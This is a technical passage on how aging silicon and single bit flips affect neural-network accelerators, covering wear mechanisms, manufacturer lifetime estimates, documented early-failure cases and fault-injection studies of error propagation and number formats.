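Neural networks make that balance hard to achieve because every inference uses the same weights. Hanif and Shafique considered an accelerator that loads its network in 20 blocks, so each memory cell cycles through the same 20 bits. Even if ones and zeros are equally common overall, more than 10% of the cells hold one value at least 70% of the time. If the whole network fits in the memory, each cell holds the same bit for as long as the network stays loaded.

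Hot carrier injection is the other main way transistors slow down. When a transistor switches, electrons accelerate towards the drain, where the field is strongest. A few gain enough energy to break bonds at the boundary with the oxide or to lodge in the oxide itself. ("Hot" refers to the electrons' energy, not the chip's temperature.) This damage barely heals. It builds up when current flows at high voltage, which in logic happens mainly during switching, so it grows with clock speed and how often the data change. A busy multiply-accumulate unit is therefore more exposed than a memory cell holding a constant bit.

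### Breakdown, drifting metal and worn flash

The gate oxide can also break down. At 1 volt across 2 nanometres, the field is 5 million volts per centimetre, and over time it creates defects at random places in the insulator. Once enough defects line up, current can cross from the gate to the silicon. The leak may start small and only slow the transistor, or it may be large enough to hold a point in the circuit at 0 or 1. Higher voltage sharply shortens the time to breakdown. A chip has millions or billions of gates, so the weakest determine when the first breakdown occurs.

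Wires wear out by electromigration. Moving electrons push metal atoms along with them. Where more atoms leave than arrive, a gap opens and the wire's resistance rises until it breaks. Where atoms pile up, they can form a bridge to the next wire. Black's equation, which the Motorola engineer James Black developed in the late 1960s, gives the median time to failure:

MTF = A × J^(−n) × e^(Ea/kT)

J is the current density, the current divided by the wire's cross-sectional area, and n is usually between 1 and 2. With n = 2, doubling the current density cuts the lifetime to a quarter. In signal wires, the current keeps changing direction and pushes many of the atoms back. Power wires carry current in only one direction, so they are more vulnerable.

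Writing and erasing wear out flash memory. Both operations use high voltage to force electrons through the insulator around the storage layer, and each cycle leaves some damage. Eventually the insulator leaks, so a cell loses its charge too soon, or it traps so much charge that the chip can no longer erase the cell properly. Manufacturers often rate the flash in microcontrollers for about 10,000 cycles. Flash that stores two bits per cell typically lasts a few thousand cycles.

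Reading flash causes very little wear, so a device can run inferences from weights stored there for years. Logging wears flash out much faster. A program that erases and rewrites the same block once a minute would use up 10,000 cycles in a week. Controllers in larger flash products therefore spread writes over all blocks.

### How heat and voltage shorten life

Most of these processes speed up exponentially with temperature. The Arrhenius factor compares the rate of wear at two absolute temperatures:

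factor = e^[(Ea/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

An activation energy of 0.7 eV and a rise from 55 °C to 105 °C (328 K to 378 K) give

(0.7 ÷ 0.0000862) × (1/328.15 − 1/378.15) ≈ 3.27

e^3.27 ≈ 26.

One year at 105 °C causes as much wear as 26 years at 55 °C. These are junction temperatures, measured at the transistors themselves, which are hotter than the surrounding air.

Microchip's *SAMA7G5/D6 Series Product Lifetime Estimation* (2025), a guide for users of two embedded processor families, has a table of temperature ratios that gives the same factor of 26 between 55 and 105 °C. The figures agree partly because an activation energy of 0.7 eV is conventional. NXP's *MCX L25 Estimated Power-on Hours* (2026), a similar guide for a microcontroller, calls this value typical and warns that a calculation with a single activation energy does not cover every way a chip can fail. For electromigration in copper,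 a value near 0.9 eV is common, and the same temperature rise then speeds up wear about 67-fold.

Short hot periods cause a disproportionate share of a chip's aging. In an example from NXP, a chip spends half its powered time at 100 °C and half at 50 °C. Its average temperature is 75 °C, but it ages as fast as it would at a constant 89 °C.

Voltage has a similarly strong effect. Microchip estimates that each additional 0.1 V on the processor core cuts lifetime by a factor of 2.7. NXP's *i.MX 8M Dual / 8M QuadLite / 8M Quad Product Lifetime Usage* (2018) gives a steeper drop for a chip family used on one of Google's boards for neural networks. At 95 °C, raising the voltage from 1.0 to 1.05 V reduces the estimated lifetime from 48,050 to 21,900 hours.

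Heat and voltage multiply each other's effects. In an example from Microchip, an industrial chip spends a quarter of its time at each of four combinations of temperature and voltage. The harshest, 125 °C at 1.25 V, accounts for 95% of the wear.

To estimate the lifetime of a chip that runs at different power levels, engineers have to add up the wear from each period rather than average the lifetimes. The 2018 NXP guide mistakenly averages them in an example where a chip runs at full power 75% of the time and at reduced power for the rest. The chip would last 29,480 hours at full power or 310,650 hours at reduced power, which gives a weighted average of 99,770 hours. Over that period, the chip would spend about 74,800 hours at full power, two and a half times the guide's full-power lifetime. Adding up the wear gives a lifetime of about 38,100 hours.

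### From a threshold shift to a wrong sum

A higher threshold leaves less voltage to drive current through the transistor. In the simplified form that Sarmadi and colleagues use, the current is proportional to the supply voltage minus the threshold voltage, and the delay is inversely proportional to the current:

delay when aged ÷ delay when new = (Vdd − Vth) ÷ (Vdd − Vth − ΔVth).

With a 0.8 V supply, a 0.3 V threshold and a 50 mV shift, the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.45, so the transistor is 11% slower. Real transistors lose a little more speed because the same defects also slow the charge moving through the channel.

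In a processor, signals pass through a chain of gates between one storage element and the next, and they must arrive before the next clock edge. The slowest chain, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. The timing guardband is the difference between the clock period and the delay of this path in a new chip. Aging uses up the guardband, and a timing error becomes possible once

delay of new path + delay added by aging > clock period.

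The guardband slows the chip from the first day, before the chip needs it. Salamin and colleagues simulated a multiply-accumulate unit modelled on those in Google's Edge TPU, a small neural accelerator for cameras and similar devices. They found that removing a ten-year guardband would raise performance by 23%. With the guardband, a unit that could run at 1 GHz when new would have to run at about 813 MHz from the start. The calculation assumes that every transistor ages by the full 50 mV, so it is a worst case. Hanif and Shafique cite a similar figure from earlier work, a slowdown of more than 20% over a device's lifetime.

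When the guardband runs out, the largest errors appear first. Multiplication involves additions in which carries pass from the lowest bit towards the highest, as in addition on paper, so the highest bits tend to settle last. If the clock edge arrives before they settle, the storage element captures an old or intermediate value. The product of two 8-bit numbers has 16 bits, and an error in the top bit changes the result by 32,768, half of the range.

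Salamin and colleagues simulated an 8-bit multiplier without a guardband on a million random inputs. After a shift of only 20 mV, one of the top two bits was wrong in roughly one multiplication in a thousand, enough to ruin the accuracy of the networks they tested. A commercial chip with an intact guardband would make no such errors after the same shift.

Timing errors do not occur in every calculation, because a circuit may finish a multiplication with short carries in time but fail on one with longer carries. Temperature and momentary drops in supply voltage can use up part of the same spare time. Neural accelerators are prone to such drops because many arithmetic units start at once. Google's *Accelerator Module datasheet* (2020) reports that a module with an Edge TPU draws less than 0.5 amperes on average but up to about 3 amperes in short bursts, and warns that a poorly designed power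 supply may not keep up. An aged chip might therefore pass a light test but fail under a full workload.

Lowering the clock frequency usually stops these errors because it lengthens the clock period. Raising the voltage also stops them but speeds up further wear. Neither repairs a broken wire or a short circuit through the oxide.

### Why low voltage reduces the margin twice

Many embedded chips lower their supply voltage to save energy. This slows further wear but makes existing wear more harmful. In the example above, the aged transistor was 11% slower at 0.8 V. At 0.6 V, the same 50 mV shift changes the ratio to 0.30 ÷ 0.25, so the transistor is 20% slower.

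A chip that switches between voltages can develop timing errors quickly. Its transistors age at high voltage, and errors can appear when the voltage drops before the transistors have recovered. Sarmadi and colleagues call this short-term aging and write that it can cause errors within hours instead of months. Their evidence comes from circuit simulation. Commercial chips normally slow their clock when they lower the voltage, which gives signals more time to arrive.

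Low voltage also lowers the critical charge for a bit flip, roughly in proportion, because the charge on a circuit node equals its capacitance times its voltage. A cell that needs 1 femtocoulomb to flip at 0.8 V needs about 0.75 femtocoulombs at 0.6 V. Wear can lower the critical charge further, because an aged p-type transistor supplies less current to restore the voltage after a particle strike.

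### Rated lifetimes and early wear

Manufacturers estimate lifetimes by running sample chips at high temperature and voltage, then converting the test hours to milder conditions. Microchip's figures for its SAMA7 embedded processors and NXP's for its i.MX 8M family show how much the conditions matter.

| Chip and grade | Clock speed | Core voltage | Junction temperature | Estimated hours | Years of constant use |
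|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMA7, industrial | 600 MHz | 1.05 V | 105 °C | 236,530 | 27 |
| SAMA7, industrial | 800 MHz | 1.15 V | 105 °C | 87,015 | 9.9 |
| SAMA7, industrial | 1 GHz | 1.25 V | 105 °C | 32,011 | 3.7 |
| SAMA7, automotive | 800 MHz | 1.15 V | 105 °C | 16,866 | 1.9 |
| i.MX 8M, commercial | 1.5 GHz | 1.0 V | 95 °C | 48,050 | 5.5 |
| i.MX 8M, commercial | 1.5 GHz | 1.05 V | 95 °C | 21,900 | 2.5 |
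| i.MX 8M, industrial | 1.3 GHz | 1.0 V | 105 °C | 64,630 | 7.4 |

Neither company guarantees these lifetimes, and an individual chip may last much longer. Few devices stay this hot all the time. Microchip estimates that the industrial chip, running at 800 MHz, would last 398,150 hours, or 45 years, at 80 °C.

Raising the SAMA7 chip's clock speed from 800 MHz to 1 GHz makes it 25% faster but cuts its estimated lifetime by 63%, because the faster clock needs a higher voltage.

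The automotive version of the SAMA7 has an estimated lifetime only about a fifth as long as the industrial version's under the same conditions. Microchip derived the automotive estimate from a qualification based on 20,000 hours of use at varying temperatures, so the lower figure reflects the lifetime the company tested for and does not show that the chip is weaker. Over 15 years, 20,000 hours is less than four hours a day, which is plausible for a car. A security camera that runs continuously reaches 20,000 hours in about 2.3 years.

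Constant use is easy to overlook when a consumer part goes into industrial equipment. NXP treats an i.MX 8M in standby as switched off, because its voltage and temperature are low enough to make wear negligible. A tablet may spend most of the day in standby, but a camera that analyses every frame does not. Estimated lifetime also depends on the chip's grade. For the industrial i.MX 8M at 1.0 V, it is about 116,000 hours when converted to 95 °C with an activation energy of 0.7 eV. This is 2.4 times the commercial estimate, although the industrial chip also runs at a slightly lower clock speed.

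How hot a chip gets often depends on its enclosure. A sealed camera in the sun or a computer behind a dashboard may have no fan, and a neural accelerator adds its own heat. An Edge TPU module connected over PCIe can reduce its clock speed when it gets hot. According to Google's datasheet, a module connected over USB runs at a fixed clock speed and the host cannot read the chip's temperature, so the device's designer has to ensure adequate cooling.

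### Failure rates of the Edge TPU

Google is unusual in publishing failure rates for a neural accelerator. An undated web page, Google's *Coral technology*, gives three values for the Edge TPU:

| Junction temperature | Failure rate | Expected failures per year among a million chips in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 9 FIT | 79 |
| 70 °C | 27 FIT | 237 |
| 85 °C | 74 FIT | 648 |

Google says it calculated these rates from the chip's qualification tests. The ratios between them correspond to an activation energy of about 0.7 eV, so the rates are probably one test result converted to three temperatures. The same conversion would give roughly 430 FIT at 115 °C, the highest junction temperature Google permits. The first public versions of the datasheet allowed 125 °C, but Google corrected this in August 2020 because that was the temperature of its life tests.

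The junction can be much warmer than the case. The datasheet lists a thermal resistance of 10 °C per watt between them. Running MobileNet v2, a small image-recognition network, at the top speed of 500 MHz takes 1.4 watts, so the junction would be about 14 °C warmer than the case if all the heat left through the case. With the case at 70 °C, the recommended maximum, the junction would be at about 84 °C, close to the 85 °C row. At 125 MHz the module uses 0.6 watts, and with the case still at 70 °C the junction would be about 8 °C cooler and the failure rate some 40% lower, but the chip would process only 141 images per second instead of 416.

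The rates apply only to the accelerator chip, and only if cooling keeps it below its maximum temperature. The host processor, memory, power supply and solder joints have their own failure rates. Google does not break the figures down by type of failure or mention radiation, and this kind of life test is not designed to count flipped bits.

The rates also do not predict how long a chip will last. At 9 FIT, the average time between failures would be about 12,700 years, but that calculation assumes a constant failure rate and so ignores wear-out. Google's table does not show when wear-out begins.

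### Documented cases of early wear

Manufacturers and regulators have documented several cases of computer parts wearing out much earlier than planned. The affected computers stopped, lost functions or became unstable. None of the documented failures was a measured neural-network error.

The best-known embedded case is Intel's Atom C2000, a low-power processor launched in 2013 for routers, storage devices and small servers. *Semi-Critical Intel Atom C2000 SoC Flaw Discovered, Hardware Fix Required* (Smith, 2017) reproduces an entry that Intel added to its list of known defects in early 2017. A clock output for a simple connection called the Low Pin Count (LPC) bus could stop working. Many devices load their start-up program over this bus and could not boot if the clock failed. Intel attributed the problem to a circuit element that degraded under heavy use faster than its quality goals allowed.

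In *Clock Signal Component Issue*, a notice to owners of its network equipment, Cisco warned that such failures could begin after about 18 months of operation, and it expected a noticeable increase from the third year. Units aged only while powered on. They showed no warning signs before failing and could not be recovered afterward. Cisco did not name the supplier, but its list of affected products describes some modules as containing "Rangeley", Intel's code name for one version of the C2000.

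Intel never published the physical mechanism behind the C2000 failures. Smith guesses that the voltage on a transistor was too high, as in a 2011 problem with Intel chips that control disk drives. Intel fixed the C2000 with a new version of the chip and offered a circuit board change that could protect chips still working.

A related problem affected processors for cars. Intel (2018) announced a new version of the Atom E3800 Automotive series because signals on the LPC bus, the slower USB connections and the memory-card interface might degrade too quickly. ServeTheHome quotes the corresponding defect entry, which refers to high activity over several years. Intel staff told AxelZ, a customer on the company's support forum, that only these circuits degrade. A neural network on such a chip would presumably compute correctly until the computer stopped or failed to boot. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel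 Updates Apollo Lake* reports that a later family of low-power Intel processors also had LPC problems.

Tesla's recall of 2021 was a case of worn flash. It covered about 135,000 Model S and Model X cars whose media computer had an Nvidia Tegra 3 processor and 8 GB of flash. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had asked for a recall in January of that year. According to its letter, the flash was good for about 3,000 write and erase cycles per block, and the cars used an average of 1.4 cycles per day:

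3,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2,140 days, or 5.9 years.

That is a reasonable life for a consumer gadget but short for a car. When the flash wore out, drivers could lose the rear-view camera image, the controls for defrosting the windows and some warning sounds. Tesla replaced the part with a 64 GB version. The new flash should last about eight times as long if each block withstands as many cycles as before and the car writes the same amount of data.

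Intel's 13th and 14th generation Core desktop processors provide a well-documented comparison for wear from excessive voltage, though they are not embedded chips. Many of them began to crash after months of use. In July 2024, Intel announced that faulty microcode, the low-level software inside the processor, was requesting too much voltage. In September 2024, it traced the instability to a circuit that distributes the clock signal within each core. This circuit ages quickly at high voltage and temperature, which distorted the clock signal and raised the minimum voltage the processor needed to work reliably.

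Intel extended the warranty by two years and issued several microcode updates, one of which limited voltage requests to 1.55 V. In May 2025 it released another update for computers that run light workloads for days on end. The updates are meant to prevent further damage but cannot repair a processor that has already degraded.

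## How one flipped bit changes a network's output

Whether a flipped bit changes the prediction depends on what the corrupted number is used for, how much the flip changes its value and how the network processes it afterwards.

### Where the flipped bit is stored

Most networks that recognize images are convolutional. Each layer slides small grids of weights, its filters, across the picture or across the previous layer's activations and computes one sum at each position. Take a layer with 16 filters that reads 16 channels (stacked grids of activations), each with 32 × 32 values. If every filter covers 3 × 3 positions in all 16 channels, each output is the sum of 144 products. The number of sums that a wrong value enters then depends on where it is:

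| Location of the flipped bit | Calculations that use the wrong value | How long the wrong value lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Input picture | up to 144 sums, if the first layer also has 16 such filters | one inference |
| Stored weight | about 1,000 sums, all in one output channel | every inference until software reloads the weight |
| Activation | up to 144 sums, spread over all 16 output channels | until the last layer that needs it has finished |
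| Partial sum | one output | a few clock cycles |
| Instruction | everything the instruction controls, possibly a whole layer | every inference until software reloads the program |
| Control register | from one block of data to the rest of the inference | until the chip writes the register again |

A bit flip in the input is usually the mildest case. It changes one colour value of one pixel by at most 128 of 255 brightness levels, much like camera noise. With 3 × 3 filters, a wrong activation deeper in the network affects a 3 × 3 patch in every channel of the next layer, then a 5 × 5 patch one layer later and a 7 × 7 patch after that. A wrong partial sum produces a single wrong activation, which spreads in the same way.

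Many weights are stored in two places. The ResNet-20 accelerator, for example, keeps its weights in DRAM and computes with on-chip copies. A flip in an on-chip copy lasts until the accelerator overwrites that copy, but a flip in DRAM appears in every copy made afterward.

The effect of an activation flip also depends on the input image, because the image determines the value that the flip changes. A corrupted weight has the same wrong value for every image. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for choosing which faults to simulate, points out that a tester can therefore flip a weight once and run all the test images with it. For activations, the tester has to choose both a location and an image.

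*Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017), an early study that many later ones build on, measured how a flipped bit's effect depends on its location. The researchers simulated Eyeriss, a research accelerator, running four image classifiers on 16-bit fixed-point numbers. In each run they flipped one random bit, with 3,000 flips for each kind of buffer, and checked for critical corruption, meaning a change in the predicted class.

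| Network | Global buffer (activations between layers) | Weight buffers | Input registers | Partial-sum registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.16% | 3.17% | 0.00% | 0.06% |
| CaffeNet | 0.07% | 2.87% | 0.00% | 0.17% |
| NiN | 0.03% | 4.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ConvNet | 69.70% | 66.37% | 70.90% | 27.98% |

In the first three networks, a flip in a weight buffer changed the class about 20 to 140 times as often as a flip in the global buffer. Flips in the small registers almost never mattered, because an input register feeds only one row of outputs and a partial-sum register feeds only the next addition.

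ConvNet is an outlier. Li and colleagues attribute its results to its small size, since it has only five layers, ten classes and no normalization to dampen errors. Even so, 70% is hard to believe. These numbers have ten bits after the binary point, so 70% of flips could change the class only if changes as small as 0.03 in a single value were enough.

To turn such percentages into failure rates, the team multiplied them by the size of each buffer and by an estimated raw upset rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit. The global buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits:

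6.125 × 20.49 ≈ 125 FIT of raw upsets

125 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.2 FIT of critical corruption for AlexNet.

AlexNet's weight buffers contribute 3 FIT, compared with 0.002 FIT from the storage elements inside the arithmetic units, which are few and hold values that the chip reads just once. Unless the chip protects the buffers with ECC, they account for nearly all of the risk.

### Faults in instructions and control circuits

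A control fault can make a chip compute with correct numbers in the wrong places. If bit 12 of an address flips, the accelerator reads data 4,096 bytes away from where it should. If the register holding the row length is wrong, every later row starts at the wrong point. A single flip can corrupt a group of outputs in a regular pattern, and beam tests of Google's Coral accelerator have recorded such patterns.

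The 2017 study left out control circuits, but Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) included them in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, which examines a commercial design that chipmakers pair with microcontrollers. They used the design's register-transfer-level description, which specifies what every storage element in the circuit does at each clock cycle. They ran two image classifiers (CifarNet and ResNet-18) and a speech recognizer (Wav2Letter), and injected more than 2 million bit flips for each. They flipped bits only in the logic's storage elements because they assumed that ECC or parity bits protected the memories.

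The size of a circuit is a poor guide to how much harm bit flips in it cause. The traversal unit, which controls the order in which data pass to and from the multiply-accumulate units, was the most vulnerable part. The activation unit, which applies functions such as ReLU to finished sums, takes up almost the same area but caused far fewer wrong results. The circuit that fetches data from external memory is twice as large as the weight decoder, but the two were about equally vulnerable because the fetching circuit is often idle.

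CifarNet, the smallest of the three networks, had the lowest rate of wrong results per inference, and Wav2Letter, the largest, had the highest. In 2017, however, ConvNet, another small network for the same ten-class pictures, had the worst results. One likely reason for the difference is that particles have less time to strike during a short inference, which lowers the rate per inference.

Tyagi and colleagues conclude that all four sizes of the accelerator, from 32 to 256 multiply-accumulate units, miss the target for ASIL D. They gave the smallest version 12% of a 10 FIT budget, or 1.2 FIT, because they estimated that it would fill 12% of a car processor's area. That limit allows about one wrong result in 10¹⁶ inferences of 0.3 milliseconds each. (The paper prints 0.12 FIT, but its limit per inference matches 1.2.) The paper's introduction gives error rates below this limit and its results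 section gives rates above it, so its ranking of the circuits is more reliable than its conclusion about ASIL D.

Control faults can also stop a chip. *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability* (Libano, Rech and colleagues, 2021) reports a neutron-beam experiment on FPGAs in which hangs made up 10 to 20% of the total cross section. The hangs occurred when the state machine, the circuit that steps the accelerator through its work, got stuck. A fully parallel version of the network, which needed no state machine, never hung.

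### A flipped weight, step by step

The 8-bit integer 5 has the bit pattern 00000101. Bits are numbered from zero at the right, so bit 6 stands for 64 and bit 7, the sign bit, stands for −128. Flipping bit 6 turns 5 into 69, and flipping the sign bit turns it into −123.

Suppose a neuron, the part of a layer that computes one activation, multiplies the inputs 10, 2 and 2 by the weights 5, −7 and 3:

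10 × 5 + 2 × (−7) + 2 × 3 = 42.

The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Finally it divides by 8, to bring the sum back into the 8-bit range, and rounds 5.25 to 5. A second neuron, which the fault does not touch, outputs 10. The last layer calculates two scores from these outputs:

car = 3 × first neuron + second neuron

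pedestrian = 4 × second neuron − first neuron.

| Change to a weight | Sum | First neuron's output | Car score | Pedestrian score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 42 | 5 | 25 | 35 | pedestrian |
| 5 becomes 69 | 682 | 85 | 265 | −45 | car (critical corruption) |
| 5 becomes −123 | −1,238 | 0 | 10 | 40 | pedestrian (tolerable corruption) |
| 3 becomes 2 | 40 | 5 | 25 | 35 | pedestrian (masked) |

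The sign flip changes the weight by twice as much as the flip in bit 6 but does not change the prediction. ReLU keeps the neuron's output from going below zero, so the fault can lower it by only 5, whereas an upward error can raise it by more than 100. With a different picture, losing this neuron's output might have changed the prediction. If the first input had been 0, no flip in the first weight would have had any effect, because their product would still be 0.

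A flipped bit can change a floating-point number much more. The 32-bit number 0.5 has an exponent field of 126 (binary 01111110), which gives 2^(126−127). Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 254 and the value to 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Multiplying that by an input of 2 or more exceeds the format's largest number, so the hardware records infinity. If a later sum contains both positive and negative infinity, the result is a special value called "not a number". Every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so a program looking for the highest score may return whichever class it checked first.

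A flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent shrinks a weight toward zero. Flipping the next bit down in the same number gives 2⁻⁶⁵, about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. This is effectively the same as removing the weight, and losing one weight has little effect on most networks.

### How later steps mask an error

ReLU masks an error completely if the correct and wrong values are both negative, because both become zero. It also produces many zeros, and a corrupted weight in the next layer has no effect when its input is zero.

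Max pooling passes on only the largest value in a small area, often 2 × 2. An error that lowers a value therefore disappears if another value in the area was already larger, while an error that raises a value above all the others in the area always passes through. ReLU similarly removes many downward errors but lets large upward ones through.

Li and colleagues found that in AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, ReLU and pooling masked an average of 84% of faults before the last layer. Of the faults that reached it, about 5.5% changed the ranking of the classes. The size of an error mattered more than the number of values it spread to. Among wrong values that changed the predicted class, 80% lay outside the range that their layer normally produced, compared with about 10% of harmless ones. This difference is the basis for activation clipping, which limits values to their normal range.

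Quantized networks round after every layer, so an error of less than half a step often disappears, as in the last row of the example, although it can push a value across a rounding boundary if the value was already close to it. Numbers outside the 8-bit range become 127 or −128, which limits large errors.

Normalization rescales activations, and its effect on errors depends on the type of normalization. AlexNet and CaffeNet apply local response normalization after their first two layers. This divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the values around it, so a huge wrong value is divided by a huge number. In the 2017 simulations, faults in these two layers rarely changed the prediction, while the two networks without such normalization showed no similar drop in changed predictions for faults in their early layers. Most later image networks use batch normalization, which during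 inference only multiplies by and adds constants fixed in training, so it does not shrink abnormally large values more than others.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, commonly use layer normalization. It subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, both calculated afresh each time. If one of n values becomes enormous, the results approach

corrupted value: √(n − 1)

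every other value: −1 ÷ √(n − 1).

If a flipped bit turns one of 256 values into a huge positive number, layer normalization rescales that value to about 16 and the other 255 to about −0.06 each. This limits the size of the error but almost erases the differences between the 255 correct values.

A residual connection is a shortcut that adds the input of a group of layers to the group's output. If a flipped bit corrupts a value inside the group, the shortcut still delivers the correct input, so the error makes up a smaller part of the total. If the flipped bit corrupts the input itself, the shortcut carries the wrong value past the layers that might have weakened it.

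An error can be masked for the last time when the network picks the class with the highest score. If the top score leads the second by 10 points, it stays ahead after any error that shifts the difference between them by less than 10. Faults in layers close to this step have few chances to be masked. In AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet, faults in the final, fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, were more likely to change the class than faults in earlier layers.

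Later studies have broadly confirmed that convolutional networks mask most faults. In their retrospective *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) compiled results for about a dozen networks, in which 0.09% to 1.6% of injected faults changed the output. These figures do not show which network is safest, because the studies injected faults at different points and in different number formats, and a simulated flip does not always behave like a real one. The compilation also leaves out ConvNet, the major exception in 2017.

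### Detection, measurement and text

A classifier that picks the highest score can give the same answer despite many errors, but a regression network outputs a quantity, such as a distance or a steering angle, so any error that reaches the output changes the answer. Ma and Bloom (2026) add in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* that regression depends on the size of the internal activations as well as their pattern. Doubling all of a classifier's scores leaves the top class unchanged, as long as the scores stay within range, but doubling a distance estimate could make a car brake too late.

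For each object it finds, an object-detection network outputs a class, a confidence score and the coordinates of a box. A fault can move the box, lower the confidence score below the threshold so that the network misses the object, or raise the score above the threshold where there is no object. One image may produce many boxes, and an error in any of them makes the output wrong.

Greater exposure does not always mean higher measured rates. In the 2025 compilation, only 0.12% and 0.09% of faults affected the outputs of two networks that steer a car, less than for most of the classifiers. Such rates depend on how large a steering error the testers tolerate. Ignoring deviations of a few degrees restores much of the masking that classification has by nature.

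A transient fault can affect a language model for longer than an image classifier, whose activations last for one picture at most. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses each token as input for the next, so a wrong token influences everything after it. To save time, the chip also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and reads them at each step. A flipped bit in this cache can persist through the rest of the answer.

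Failures are also harder to identify in a language model, because two different sentences may both be good answers. In 2024, Tyagi and colleagues called the definition of silent data corruption for such models an open question. A tester who counts every changed word as corruption will report a much higher rate than one who counts only wrong answers.

### Which bits do the most harm

In the 2017 simulations, only a few bits in each number had much effect on the predicted class when flipped. These were the high exponent bits in floating-point numbers, especially when they flipped from 0 to 1, and the bits before the binary point in fixed-point numbers. Flips in a floating-point number's sign or fraction rarely changed the class, because most values in a network are close to zero and stay close to zero after such a flip.

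How much a flipped bit changes a value depends on the range of the number format. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats in CaffeNet, one with 21 bits before the binary point and one with five. In the format with the larger range, flipping bit 30 changes a value by about a million, and it changed the predicted class in 26.65% of runs. In the other format, the same flip changes a value by 16, and it changed the class in only 0.22% of runs.

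These results suggest that flipping a more significant bit does more harm. Many fault-injection tools rely on this rule to save time by starting with the top bits. Weng, Meza and colleagues (2025) tested the rule in *PrioriFI* by flipping bits in the weights of three small quantized networks, two of them for particle-physics detectors, and measuring how much the output got worse. They found many exceptions, which they attribute to later steps such as ReLU that can mask a large error while letting a smaller one through. The example above, where the flip in bit 6 was worse than the sign flip, is an exception of this kind.

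The team scored how consistently each network followed the rule that flipping a more significant bit does more harm, from −1 (never) to +1 (always). The three networks scored 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40. If the score is the share of comparisons that follow the rule minus the share that break it, the more significant bit was more harmful in only 63 to 70% of comparisons. The rule is useful for deciding which bits to examine first, but a designer who protects only the top bits will leave some harmful ones unprotected.

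In more than 150,000 trials on 32-bit floating-point weights, *Memory Efficient Soft Error Mitigation for CNN Accelerators* found that flips in bits 24, 25 and 26, in the lower half of the exponent, were more harmful than flips in some higher exponent bits. The usual size of weights may explain this. A weight of 0.05 has the exponent field 01111010. Bit 29 is already 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight almost to zero. Bit 25 is 0, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 16, to 0.8. The top exponent bit, bit 30, is the most dangerous because it is 0 in every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude.

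### Is low precision safer?

8-bit integer weights have fewer bits that particles can hit than 32-bit floating-point weights, have no exponent, and need much smaller multipliers. But Ma and Bloom point out that each bit in an 8-bit weight matters more to the result.

A flip in a random bit of an n-bit integer changes its value, on average, by 1/n of its full range, which is 6.25% for 16 bits and 12.5% for 8 bits. Halving the number of bits therefore doubles the average size of a flip but halves the number of flips, so the two effects can cancel out. This is only a rough guide, because networks do not respond to errors in proportion to their size, but it suggests that switching from floating-point numbers to integers does more to limit the effect of memory faults than shortening the integers does.

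The 2017 simulations also suggest that critical corruption depends on a number format's range rather than its length. For faults in the arithmetic units running AlexNet, the rate of critical corruption was 0.42 FIT with a wide-range 32-bit fixed-point format, but 0.002 FIT with both a narrow-range 32-bit format and a 16-bit format of the same narrow range. However, the narrow formats cut values off at 32, while activations in AlexNet's first layer normally ran from about −692 to 663. The team compared each faulty run with a fault-free one, so the low error rates do not show that the network still classified pictures accurately.

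The best physical evidence comes from the FPGA experiment by Libano and colleagues. They built versions of the same small network in three number formats to classify handwritten digits. All three versions classified 95% of digits correctly, and the neutron beam test used 100 images that they classified correctly without radiation. Over about 64 hours, the chips received as many neutrons as they would in roughly 3 million years at sea level.

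| Version | Reduction in circuitry, compared with 32-bit | Reduction in cross section for wrong outputs | Share of wrong outputs with a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | – | – | 7% |
| 16-bit floating point | about 40% | 22% | about 18% |
| 8-bit integer | 64% | 72% | about 15% |

Libano and colleagues calculated that the 8-bit version completes 4.08 × 10¹⁵ inferences per radiation failure at sea level, 6.7 times as many as the 32-bit version's 0.61 × 10¹⁵. Part of the gain comes from speed, since a faster circuit finishes more inferences before the next particle strikes. A camera that analyses a fixed number of frames per second doesn't benefit from the extra speed, so its improvement is about 3.6-fold.

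Each error also mattered more at low precision. The 8-bit version's cross section was 72% lower than the 32-bit version's, but after multiplying by the share of errors that produced a wrong digit, its rate of radiation-induced misreadings was only about 40% lower. The 16-bit floating-point version misread digits about twice as often as the 32-bit version, even though it produced fewer wrong outputs. Accepting outputs within 1% of the correct value would remove 43% of the 32-bit version's tolerable errors but none of the 8-bit version's, because a single step in an 8-bit number is usually more than 1% of its value.

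Every error in this experiment persisted when the team ran the same picture again, which suggests that the neutrons mostly flipped bits in the FPGA's configuration memory. The improvement therefore reflects the smaller circuit more than the shorter weights. Processors with fixed circuits may gain less from shorter weights, and the team warns that more complex networks could behave differently.

*The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a more recent experiment on stored weights, had similar results. It used electromagnetic pulses to cause faults in a memory chip holding four image classifiers. After a single induced fault, the floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy, but the 8-bit version of VGG-11, a relatively large network, still ranked the correct class first about 70% of the time. Pulses disturb memory differently from particles, so the experiment indicates how much damage corrupted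 weights can do, but not how often it would happen in the field.

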